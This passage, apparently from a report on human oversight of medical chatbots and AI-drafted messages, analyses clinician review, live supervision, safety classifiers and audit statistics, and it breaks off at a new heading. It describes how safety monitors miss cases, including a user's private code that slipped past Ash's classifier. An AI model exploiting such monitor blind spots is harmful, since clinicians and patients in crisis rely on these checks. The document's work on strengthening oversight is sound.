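Better drafts would help, and hospitals have some choice over which model writes them. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, with drafts from two models that the hospital managed itself. Across 51 messages, clinicians rated the drafts from the hospital's models higher and thought they would need less editing. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and narrower for correctness, which suggests that drafts can become much more pleasant to read without becoming much safer. Clinicians still had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations.

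### How clinics can tell that approval has become a formality

Clinics may have reasons to keep a reviewer even after review has stopped catching errors. For example, some laws that require telling patients when AI wrote a message exempt messages a clinician has reviewed. A clinic therefore needs its own signs that review still catches errors, and those signs depend on four design choices.

**What the AI may say before approval.** A portal tool sends the patient nothing until the clinician approves it. g-AMIE can hold a whole conversation first, which saves more of the physician's time but can let patients receive advice too early. One physician in the study told a patient, before the reviewer had seen the case, that she was ordering blood work and that it was important to adjust the dose of the patient's epilepsy drug. A chatbot could do the same. Its questions can also hint at a diagnosis,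 since a patient who has just answered six questions about weight loss and family cancers is likely to suspect cancer. The clinic should check a sample of conversations for early advice and ask patients whether they acted on anything before the physician's message arrived. If many did, approval is coming too late to inform their decisions. The rule against giving advice before approval also needs an exception for emergencies, because the AI should immediately tell someone with crushing chest pain that he needs an ambulance.

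The ten physicians who helped design g-AMIE's screen were right to insist that the transcript sit beside the draft. Omissions are particularly hard to spot, according to *For the record*, because the reviewer has to recognise that something is missing. In a portal, the equivalent of the transcript is the patient's message and the relevant parts of her record. Displaying the source only helps if reviewers look at it. It is a warning sign if they seldom open or scroll through the transcript while audits keep finding notes that leave out or contradict what the patient said.

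If sending a draft takes one click and changing it takes two minutes, a tired clinician will be tempted to send it as is. g-AMIE's reviewers at least had to choose between sending the message and asking to see the patient. Clinicians could also tell the AI what to change. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine ophthalmologists answering 144 questions about cataract surgery. Giving instructions took less effort than editing the text directly but introduced errors, so the clinician has to read the new version as carefully as the first.

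The warning sign for one-click approval is an edit rate that falls while the drafts' error rate holds steady. Neither number is enough alone. As Poursoltan and colleagues observed, a clinician who edits very little may simply be getting accurate drafts. To find the error rate, the clinic has to save the original drafts and have other clinicians check a random sample. It can then calculate a minimum number of missed errors:

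share of drafts sent with an error ≥ error rate − edit rate

The edit rate here is the share of drafts that a clinician edits or discards. If 7% of drafts contain a serious error and her edit rate is only 3%, at least 4% of all drafts still contain a serious error when she sends them. That is more than half of the drafts that had one.

The formula does not flag a clinician who edits 40% of drafts, but she might be editing only the greetings, so the clinic has to count the errors she corrects. Suppose a department gets 1,000 drafts a month, of which 70 contain a serious error. In January its clinicians edit 400 drafts and correct 56 of the errors. In June they edit 150. If they still correct 55 errors, they have only stopped adjusting the tone, but if they correct 21, they have probably stopped reading carefully, and 49 patients a month receive a reply with a serious error.

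Departments should also look at each clinician separately, because an average can hide the few who approve everything. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) examined how 207 clinicians edited notes that an AI had drafted from recordings of visits. Four changed almost nothing in any section, while 28 rewrote their notes heavily, and specialty did not explain the difference. The four may have had unusually simple visits or preferred the AI's style, but an auditor with only a few hours should still start with their notes.

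Reviewing g-AMIE's drafts took more than half as long as a full consultation. If a manager expects physicians to approve each case in a minute, they will do so without reviewing it properly. In one simulation covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. A clinic can work out the minimum review time for its own cases. A 500-word note and a 1,500-word transcript take eight minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves the case after 40 seconds hasn't read them both. Reviews that take no longer for complicated cases than for simple ones are also a bad sign.

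Clinicians' own accounts suggest that such skimming is common. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use AI to draft documents, found that they checked about 70% of the content on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the AI more checked less, and those who had seen more errors checked more. Some may have skimmed only the parts that rarely go wrong, which would be a sensible use of limited time. But if trust makes people check less, then as a tool improves from one serious error in 20 drafts to one in 200, clinicians could gradually stop doing most of the checking that used to catch its errors.

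## Supervising every conversation

A clinician who approves every draft can keep a bad one from the patient, but the patient has to wait. Alternatively, the chatbot can reply at once while a clinician reads along and deals with mistakes as they happen or soon afterwards. Researchers have tested versions of this with real users at a clinic in Boston, in a French health insurer's chat service and in a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot.

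### A physician watching each chat

The Boston study had the closest supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 adults who chatted with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, between April and November 2025. All had booked urgent care appointments at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and they used the chatbot up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the patient's problem and then, unlike the restricted g-AMIE, told the patient which conditions might explain it, as possibilities to discuss at the appointment. The clinician was meant to get the transcript and a summary before seeing the patient.

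Seven physicians shared the supervision. One of them watched each chat from start to finish on a video call while the patient shared their screen. The physician's camera and microphone were off, but the patient knew someone was watching. The physician had to interrupt if the patient or anyone else was at immediate risk of harm, if the chat was seriously distressing the patient, if something in it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards the physician stayed on the call to answer concerns and correct anything AMIE had got wrong.

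The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats but stepped in with remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that the patient's operation was still to come, when it had already happened. The advice about emergency care could easily have mattered, but a count of stopped chats leaves it out.

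Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the patients' records and agreed on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments (90%). It was among the first three suggestions for 73 patients and came first for 55. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because in 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis and it rested on the judgement of a clinician who might have read AMIE's list. However, AMIE was not significantly less accurate in the cases that a test had confirmed.

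AMIE also wrote treatment plans, which neither patients nor their clinicians saw. Physicians compared these with the clinicians' plans without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness but rated AMIE's plans less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians, unlike AMIE, could examine the patient and read the medical record.

The study left out people with mental health complaints, because nobody had validated AMIE for them. It also left out pregnant patients and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care. It therefore provides very little evidence about suicide risk, or about whether AMIE sends people to hospital when it should. One patient booked for another reason but turned out during the chat to want to talk about mental health, so the researchers had to exclude them. A clinic that keeps mental health out of a chatbot's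 remit will need a plan for patients who bring it up anyway.

### What no stops in 100 chats can rule out

Suppose that a share p of chats like these really need a stop. The probability of seeing none in 100 chats is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 3%. This upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of chats, and the same calculation gave the earlier bound for Woebot's 2,207 replies. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. If AMIE had talked to all of those patients, a 3% rate would have meant about 43 chats that needed stopping. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 chats without a stop.

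The 3% bound is probably too optimistic. Halfway through the study AMIE became slow, and the researchers switched it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model therefore handled only about 50 chats, which gives a bound of nearly 6% for each. The calculation also assumes that supervisors recognised every chat that needed a stop. If they would have recognised only half, the bound for all 100 chats doubles to about 6%. Patients may also behave differently when they know a doctor is watching. Brodeur and colleagues think the doctor's presence probably discouraged patients from challenging AMIE with things they had read online, and such challenges can make a chatbot's replies less safe.

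The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what supervision added. The supervisors never stopped a chat, so their power to do so made no visible difference. They did speak to three patients, but nobody knows whether any of them would have come to harm otherwise.

### Rating each reply within 15 minutes

Since 2020 the French health insurer Alan has let its members message a doctor through its app. In 2024 it added a chatbot called Mo. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week test of it. Mo's replies go to the patient immediately. A general practitioner (GP) has to rate each one within 15 minutes and can stop Mo at any point. The GP can also hide a reply from the patient, but must then take over the conversation. When Mo has finished, the GP reviews the whole conversation and writes to the patient to confirm the advice or add to it.

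Mo completed 298 conversations in the study. Lizée and colleagues report that the GPs rated 45 of its 1,265 messages (3.6%) as poor and hid three more, none of which led to harm. The GPs flagged one conversation for potentially dangerous inaccuracies but judged none dangerous overall, which puts the upper bound on the rate of dangerous conversations at 1%.

Mo typically answered in about 12 seconds and patients in about a minute, and Mo sent roughly four messages per conversation, so many conversations must have ended within ten minutes. A GP could therefore have met the fifteen-minute deadline every time without reading anything until Mo had finished. In those cases the main protection was the GP's compulsory message at the end. That message would reach most patients before they acted on bad advice, but it would come too late for someone Mo had wrongly told to take another dose immediately.

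Lizée and colleagues offered Mo to a random half of eligible patients, and the rest talked only to doctors. Patients who used Mo were slightly more satisfied (4.58 out of 5, against 4.42) and found the information clearer, although only a fifth of patients gave ratings. Doctors were involved in both groups, so the comparison tests the effect of adding Mo, not of supervising it. Nobody rated the GPs' own messages in the same way, so we can't tell whether doctors do better than 3.6%. Five of the six authors work for Alan. Like AMIE, Mo mostly avoided mental health. It withdrew from 640 of 1,566 conversations because they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress.

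### The staff behind Therabot

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited 210 people through social media advertisements, randomly gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the others on a waiting list. For four weeks, Therabot's users received daily prompts to talk to it, and they could continue without prompts for another four. They sent it an average of 260 messages each. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

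Accounts differ on whether staff checked Therabot's replies before or after users saw them. According to *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, a human reviewed every message before it went out. *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human* (2025), a Medscape report reposted by Awesome Capital, describes staff examining the replies and contacting users after inappropriate ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reports that clinicians had to contact participants 13 times to correct the chatbot. Brodeur and colleagues also describe the trial this way.

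Staff much more likely checked the replies after they were sent. They would have had no reason to contact someone about a reply they had already blocked, and approving every message would have required a person on duty whenever anyone wanted to chat. If staff did check afterwards, all 13 inappropriate replies reached users. Olisaeloka and colleagues call Therabot's oversight the most rigorous human-in-the-loop approach in their review, but it would not meet the definition used here, because the replies took effect before anyone checked them.

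According to Crisis Now, a website about crisis care, Therabot kept talking to a user at high risk while a flashing button offered a direct connection to crisis lines and the emergency number. Meanwhile, a member of the Therabot team would call or text the user to assess the danger.

On average, users' symptoms of depression fell by 51%, their anxiety by 31% and their concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages measure change from the start of the trial, and people on waiting lists tend to improve too. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that depression scores fell by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list, so about 3.5 points, or a little over half of the improvement, can be attributed to the treatment.

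Some of those 3.5 points may come from the hope people feel when they get a treatment straight away. Other care probably explains little of the improvement, because almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were receiving none, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, compares the size of the effect to that of a full course of therapy. But the trial had no group that saw therapists, and he says in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025) that he wants to run that comparison next.

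The trial tested Therabot with staff supervising it. Staff intervened 28 times, too few to explain much of the average improvement in symptoms, so the chatbot probably produced most of whatever benefit is real. But without the staff, nobody would have corrected the 13 replies, and the people who set off the 15 safety interventions would have had only the chatbot and the button. Therabot's researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous to someone in a crisis if clinicians don't oversee it.

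### Delay, cost and what each arrangement can prevent

| | AMIE in Boston | Mo | Therabot |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff see a reply | As the patient does | Within 15 minutes | Probably after the user has read it |
| What staff can do | Interrupt the chat, correct errors in the debrief | Hide the reply, take over, correct the advice at the end | Contact the user, correct the reply, arrange help |
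| Harm they can prevent | Nearly any harm they recognise in time | Harm from acting on the advice after the GP's message | Harm that takes longer to happen than staff take to read and respond |
| Staff time | One physician for the whole chat and debrief | A GP to rate each message and write to the patient | Staff to read every reply and contact some users |

The Boston arrangement used more physician time than an ordinary appointment, because the patient still saw another clinician afterwards. It also needed a computer that could share its screen, which ruled out people who had only a phone. About 7% of those who enrolled couldn't finish because of problems with their devices. These drawbacks are reasonable in a first study with real patients, but few clinics could sustain the arrangement every day.

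The clinician time would be even harder to justify for a therapy chatbot. Therabot's users spent an average of 6.2 hours with it over four weeks. A clinician watching live would have needed that much time for each user, nearly twice as long as four weekly 50-minute therapy sessions. Reading 260 exchanges afterwards, at ten seconds each, would take only about 43 minutes.

Live supervision makes more sense when a therapist would be there anyway. With ExpandXR, an exposure therapy tool that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, the therapist watches the AI character throughout and can make the scenario less intense or end it.

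Mo is somewhere in between, and the GP time it needs depends on how many conversations one GP can follow at once. Someone still had to read everything, rate it and write to the patient. Lizée and colleagues did not measure the GPs' workload, so their study can't show whether Mo saved time.

### Using supervised trials to decide about unsupervised use

Critics can reasonably object that a trial in which staff read every conversation is weak evidence of what will happen when nobody does. The staff may have prevented the harms the trial was supposed to detect, and users may confide different things to a chatbot when they know people are reading.

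Supporters can reply that a supervised trial is the safest way to find out how often a chatbot goes wrong. Staff corrected Therabot 13 times among 106 people. If a health service gave the same chatbot to 10,000 similar people for a similar time, it could expect about 1,200 replies that needed correcting, though the plausible range is about 650 to 2,100 because the original count is so small. It could also expect about 1,400 occasions on which staff would have contacted someone about their safety. A service considering removing the staff can then ask how serious the errors were and who, if anyone, would respond to the people in danger.

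The reply is convincing only if supervisors record their findings in enough detail. Mo's GPs rated every message, so the study counted 45 poor ones that they let stand as well as the three they hid. The Boston study's main safety measure was the number of stopped chats, which is much less informative. Stopping a chat also means nobody learns whether the chatbot would have corrected itself in the next message. Reading the chat soon afterwards protects the patient less but shows more clearly how the chatbot behaves by itself.

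Like test scores, error counts may no longer be accurate after the developer changes the model, and Jacobson stresses that Therabot's results don't apply to other companies' chatbots. The counts also leave out any errors the supervisors missed, so a second clinician should check a random sample here too.

None of this shows how many patients supervision protects from harm. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to live supervision or same-day review, with crisis alerts for both groups. None of the three studies did this. If serious harm affected 1% of patients and live supervision halved it, the trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could still compare how many dangerous replies patients read before anyone corrected them.

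## Sending selected conversations to clinicians

In the studies of Mo and Therabot, staff looked at everything the chatbot wrote. Grow Therapy's coaching chatbot held 352,649 conversations in about ten months, and clinicians read only some of them. Software selects most of the conversations they read, so clients' safety depends partly on whether it flags the ones a clinician needs to see.

### How Grow Therapy chooses what people read

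Licensed clinical psychologists wrote the chatbot's instructions, which allow it to help clients practise skills from established therapies between sessions. It must not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide someone through a traumatic memory or handle a crisis, and it refers clients who need any of these to their therapist or a crisis line. If the chatbot keeps to these limits, reviewers have fewer kinds of mistake to look for. The company checks whether it does before release, partly by trying to trick it into acting as a therapist. An outside security firm also tests the chatbot.

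While a client chats with the coach, a second language model checks each message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. Because this model is separate from the coach, it can still assess the danger if the coach has started to agree with everything the client says. The response depends on how serious the signs are. If a client describes fights with her husband, the system might ask whether she feels safe at home. If a client says he is thinking of killing himself, the system pauses the conversation, shows him a crisis line and notifies his therapist, who decides when he can use the coach again.

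Another model scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers read the badly scored conversations and the random sample mentioned earlier. They also read a larger share of unusually long conversations and give priority to any in which the safety model intervened. Their findings have led the company to adjust its safety thresholds and the chatbot's memory.

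The therapist may not see the notice promptly, because she could be with another client or asleep when it arrives. Scult and colleagues don't report how many conversations the system paused or how quickly therapists responded. Sona had dedicated staff, who usually began calling within minutes, but in the study's second phase they worked only five days a week. Eight of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend. Of the people Sona's clinicians reached in that phase, 60% were already getting mental health support, and Glasner and colleagues suggest involving a person's existing clinician where that is safe. A system could sensibly notify the treating therapist first, then pass the alert to an on-call clinician if the therapist hasn't opened it within, say, 15 minutes.

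### What the fourfold difference leaves out

Scult and colleagues found that reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. They also say that the flags captured a substantial proportion of the quality problems, but whether that is true depends on how many conversations the software flagged, which they don't report.

If the software flagged 100 of every 1,000 conversations, and reviewers rated 20% of the flagged ones and 5% of the others poor, it would catch 20 poor conversations and miss 45, more than two-thirds of the total. If it flagged 250 and the percentages stayed the same, it would catch 50 and miss about 38. In both cases, the rate of poor conversations is four times as high among the flagged ones. The reviewers may also have known which conversations were flagged, which could have influenced their ratings.

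Reviewers were less likely to agree that a badly scored conversation was a problem when the safety model had also intervened. Scult and colleagues think the intervention had often already improved the conversation. Another possible explanation is that the scoring model gives lower scores to conversations interrupted by a crisis message, in which case many of those low scores were false alarms.

The fourfold figure is about quality in general, and the paper gives no count of missed crises. The two authors who don't work for Grow Therapy also have ties to it, one as an adviser and one as a research collaborator. The company could publish how many conversations from the random sample its reviewers have read and how many of those contained a danger that the safety model missed.

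### Could clinicians read everything?

Clinicians could review every conversation after it ends, although Scult and colleagues argue that they can't review every output at the scale needed. The chatbot held about 1,160 conversations a day. Assuming five minutes each, reading them all would take about 97 hours a day, or 16 people reading for six hours each. If their time costs $60 an hour, this would cost $5 per conversation, or about $2.1 million a year.

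The treating therapists could also share the work. More than half of the company's 25,000 or more clinicians have at least one client who uses the chatbot. If 12,500 therapists divided the conversations evenly, each would have less than one a week, or about three minutes of reading. This is possible, though some therapists would have far more conversations than others, and the company would have to pay them all for the work.

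Approving each reply before the client sees it would be much harder, because someone would have to be on duty at all hours. Even then, if a conversation had ten replies and each approval took a minute, the client would spend ten minutes waiting.

The better arguments for selective review are about attention and delay. Scult and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to keep watching for rare events for more than half an hour. Suppose one conversation in 200 involves serious risk. A reviewer who reads 72 a day would see one about every three days, and the rest would be about less serious problems, such as exam stress and quarrels with friends. Reading conversations the next morning is also too late for someone in danger tonight, whereas the safety model can respond during the conversation. A company that could afford to read everything would therefore still need automatic flags.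 Whether it should also read the unflagged conversations depends on how many serious cases the flags miss.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose 50 of 10,000 conversations involve serious risk. The safety model has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 45 of the 50. Its specificity is 95%, so it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950.

| | Serious risk | No serious risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
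| Flagged | 45 | 498 | 543 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 45 out of 543, or about 8%, so a reviewer will find no serious risk in 11 of every 12 flagged conversations. The value was even lower in the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, which excluded people with suicidal thoughts. In that study, 8% of participants set off at least one alert, and none of them needed a phone call.

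These false alarms are manageable if a flag only means that someone reads the conversation. At five minutes each, reading the 543 flagged conversations takes 45 hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. The false alarms do more harm if every flag pauses a conversation, because 498 people who wanted help with something else would lose their coach until a therapist restored it.

The developer can choose a different threshold, which changes sensitivity and specificity together. The figures below are invented, but they show the usual trade-off.

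| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Risks caught | Risks missed | False alarms | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 99% | 40 | 10 | 100 | 12 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 45 | 5 | 498 | 45 hours |
| Lenient | 98% | 85% | 49 | 1 | 1,493 | 128 hours |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches five more people in danger and takes about seven hours of reading for each. Moving to the lenient threshold catches four more and takes about 21 hours for each. Many clinics would accept that workload if they had the staff.

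If a clinic has too few reviewers, a lenient threshold can reduce the number of true cases they see. Suppose they have time to read 600 conversations. With the middle threshold, they can read all 543 flagged conversations, including the 45 true cases among them. The lenient threshold flags 1,542 conversations, including 49 true cases, but reviewers who read 600 of them in random order will see only about 19 of those cases. Sorting the flags by estimated risk would help, but a clinic should still avoid raising more flags than its reviewers can read.

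Using more than one threshold also makes sense. Showing someone a helpline number does little harm if the software is wrong, so a weak sign can be enough. Pausing the chat or waking a therapist should require a stronger sign. Grow Therapy grades its responses this way, although it hasn't published the sensitivity or specificity of any of them.

### A threshold that reviewers could not keep up with

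The American company Slingshot AI had to raise a threshold while auditing its mental health chatbot, Ash. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) draws on 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all with users who had agreed to share their data for research. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot itself can recommend a crisis line, and a separate classifier displays a banner with crisis resources if it detects suicidal thoughts or self-harm in the user's messages.

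For the audit, a model judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not. In September, one positive reading out of four was enough to send a conversation to the clinicians, who reviewed 276 and confirmed 45 (16%). Reviewing that many was more work than they could sustain, so in December the researchers required three positive readings. The clinicians then reviewed 68 conversations and confirmed 35 (51%).

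The September batch included 318 conversations with only one or two positive readings, which the stricter rule might have missed. The audit found no user at risk among them who had not received crisis resources. The change therefore seems to have saved a lot of work while missing little, at least for the kinds of danger the judge can recognise.

Across both batches, clinicians confirmed 80 conversations with suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. The classifier and the judge both flagged another 456 conversations, which clinicians did not check. Even if all 456 were true cases, the classifier caught at most 85% (456 of 536). The chatbot recommended crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations. In the other three, all about self-harm, the user got neither the banner nor a crisis line.

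One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot, which had received the explanation, decoded them and gave crisis resources. A clinic that sent its reviewers only the conversations this classifier flagged would have missed this one. Receiving a crisis number doesn't make someone safe, and the audit did not follow users to find out what happened next.

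### Auditing the conversations without flags

In the worked example, five dangerous conversations are hidden among 9,457 that have no flag. Suppose a clinician reads 200 of the 9,457 at random. The chance of finding at least one of the five is

1 − (1 − 200/9,457)⁵ ≈ 0.10

so nine audits out of ten will find nothing. A clean result is also nearly worthless as reassurance. By the rule used earlier for AMIE, finding none in 200 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean about 140 missed dangers. The safety model would then have caught 45 out of 185, a sensitivity of 24%. For a 95% chance of finding even one of the five, the clinician would have to read about 4,260 conversations.

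Small audits become more useful when a company combines their results. If Grow Therapy had the same rates as the example and read 200 unflagged conversations for every 10,000 it held, it would have read about 7,000 in ten months and could expect to find three or four missed dangers, enough to roughly estimate the total number missed.

Using the safety model's scores to choose conversations helps even more. A safety model usually gives each conversation a score, and its misses are more likely to be just below the threshold than far below it. If four of the five missed dangers were among the 500 conversations with the next-highest scores, reading 200 of those would find at least one about 87% of the time. The clinician should still read some of the rest at random, because the model may give a very low score to language it can't interpret, such as a private code.

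To estimate the total number of misses from a mixed sample, the auditor has to weight each miss by the number of conversations it represents. She read 200 of the 500 conversations near the threshold, so each miss there counts as 2.5. If she also reads 200 of the remaining 8,957, each miss there counts as about 45.

A clinic can also look for misses by starting from known emergencies. When a client attempts suicide or goes to hospital in a crisis, the therapist often finds out. Someone can then read that client's recent conversations and check whether the system flagged any of them. This finds misses with far less reading, but it can't produce an overall miss rate, because many dangerous conversations don't lead to a recorded emergency.

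Published audits often leave out unflagged conversations. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, reviewers read 224 of 2,035 conversations, chosen because software had flagged them or the user had left negative feedback. They confirmed five critical problems. The chatbot was meant only to provide information about Parkinson's disease, but in three of the five cases a user was explicitly suicidal and the chatbot failed to direct them to help. The other 1,811 conversations might contain more such failures. Sona's clinicians did look for missed cases and found none, but they checked only the conversations of participants who had already reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire or set off an alert.

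In the first version of their Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues checked only conversations the judge had flagged, and acknowledged that this gives a lower bound on the number of misses. For the revised version, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the judge or classifier had labelled them. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and the chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six.

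From these results, Stamatis and colleagues calculate that Ash fails to give crisis resources to someone who needs them in at most 0.5% of all conversations. Only 1% of the sampled conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so that rate could mean that Ash fails half of the people at risk. Based on the six cases alone, the upper bound on the failure rate among people at risk is 39%. The true rate is probably much lower, since the larger audit found so few failures, but that audit depended on a judge whose sensitivity the researchers could also test on only six cases.

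An audit would need about 60 conversations with people at risk, all without a failure, to bring the upper bound on the failure rate among them down to 5%. If 1% of conversations involve someone at risk, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 randomly chosen conversations to find those 60, which would take 500 hours at five minutes each. A large company could do this once a year. It should report the result as a share of the people at risk, because a rate across all conversations will look good for any chatbot whose users are mostly safe.

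### What happened when hospitals sent suicide alerts

Hospitals have also tested whether clinicians act on automatic suicide alerts. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in three groups of neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. These clinics did not routinely ask every patient about suicide, although some neurological diseases raise the risk. Software used diagnoses, medicines, earlier visits and demographic information to estimate each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days.

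The software calculated a patient's suicide risk at check-in. If it was 2% or more, which happened at 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), the system randomly chose one of two alerts. With the interrupting alert, a window popped up on the clinician's screen. With the passive one, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician had to hover over them to see the same window.

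| | Interrupting alert (289 visits) | Passive alert (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment recorded in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The interrupting alert made clinicians more likely to ask about suicide, but they still chose not to at 58% of the visits. When they did decide to ask, the notes contained an assessment only about half the time. With the passive alert, the rate of recorded assessments was half the 8% for comparable patients in the same months of the previous year, when there was no alert. The clinics may have changed in other ways between the two years, but there is no sign that the passive alert helped.

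This suggests that therapists may not read notices a chatbot company leaves in their portal. The company would do better to interrupt therapists only for the strongest signs, because if it interrupts them for every flag and 11 out of 12 are false alarms, they will soon learn to dismiss the interruptions.

The trial could not show whether either alert prevented suicide attempts. Neither group had any recorded attempts or episodes of suicidal thinking in the 30 days after the visits. The model's earlier record suggests that few attempts were likely in a trial of this size. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *clinical decision support to prevent suicide*, the trial's registry entry, says clinicians would need to screen 271 high-risk patients to find one who goes on to attempt suicide. At that rate the trial would have had about two attempts, far fewer than the roughly 20 implied by the model's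 average predicted risk of a little over 3%. Finding none is therefore almost no evidence about whether the alerts prevent attempts. The researchers might also have missed attempts treated at other hospitals.

A trial in these clinics would need about 12,700 visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in suicide attempts. This assumes that one flagged patient in 271 attempts suicide within 30 days and, optimistically, that an alert halves that rate. The Vanderbilt clinics would have taken about 21 years to provide the visits for both groups. The Vanderbilt trial had no group without an alert, and Walsh and colleagues call for a larger trial that compares the interrupting alert with ordinary care.

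Alerts based on health records also rely on poor predictions. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (2025), a review and meta-analysis, found that such algorithms classify as low risk more than half of the people who later go to hospital for self-harm or die by suicide. They did no better than traditional risk scales. Chatbot safety models have an easier task, because they look for what a person is saying now instead of predicting a future act from old diagnoses. But they can't detect danger in someone who never mentions it. In both cases, clinicians shouldn't treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a patient is safe.

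Two larger trials may show whether health-record alerts help patients. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes one in the behavioural health clinics of three American health systems. In a stepped-wedge trial, clinics start using the new system at different times in a random order, so researchers can compare clinics that have started with those still waiting. No results appear to be available yet, and nobody seems to have run a comparable trial of flags from chatbot conversations.

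The other trial needs fewer patients because it is in an emergency department, where a larger share of patients go on to attempt suicide. According to its registry entry, Massachusetts General Hospital's *Effectiveness and Implementation of a Clinician Decision Support System*, it aims to enrol 4,000 people and was still recruiting in April 2026. Clinicians receive risk scores for a random selection of patients, and the researchers count suicide attempts over the next six months. If 10% of patients would otherwise attempt suicide in that time, two groups of 2,000 would be enough to detect a fall to about 7.5%. The researchers also plan to examine whether the scores change clinicians' decisions, which would help explain the result if the number of attempts stays the same.

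## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Reviewers who approve drafts and follow up on flags protect patients only if they notice what is wrong. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI-generated text effectively and consistently. A clinic can test its reviewers much as it would test a safety classifier, by giving them cases with known answers and measuring their sensitivity and specificity.

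### Why people miss rare errors

During the Second World War, British radar operators missed signals, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to find out why. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one a second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened only 12 times in the roughly 1,800 movements of each half hour. People caught about 85% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 75% after that. Their performance declined less if they took a break every half hour, or if someone told them each time whether they had caught the signal.

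A clinician reviewing drafts works at her own pace and has to think about what she reads, which may keep her more alert than watching a dial would. But the errors she needs to catch are much harder to see than a double step, and the AI has already proposed an answer, so automation bias adds to boredom. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of software that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

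*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

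### Physicians given wrong advice on purpose

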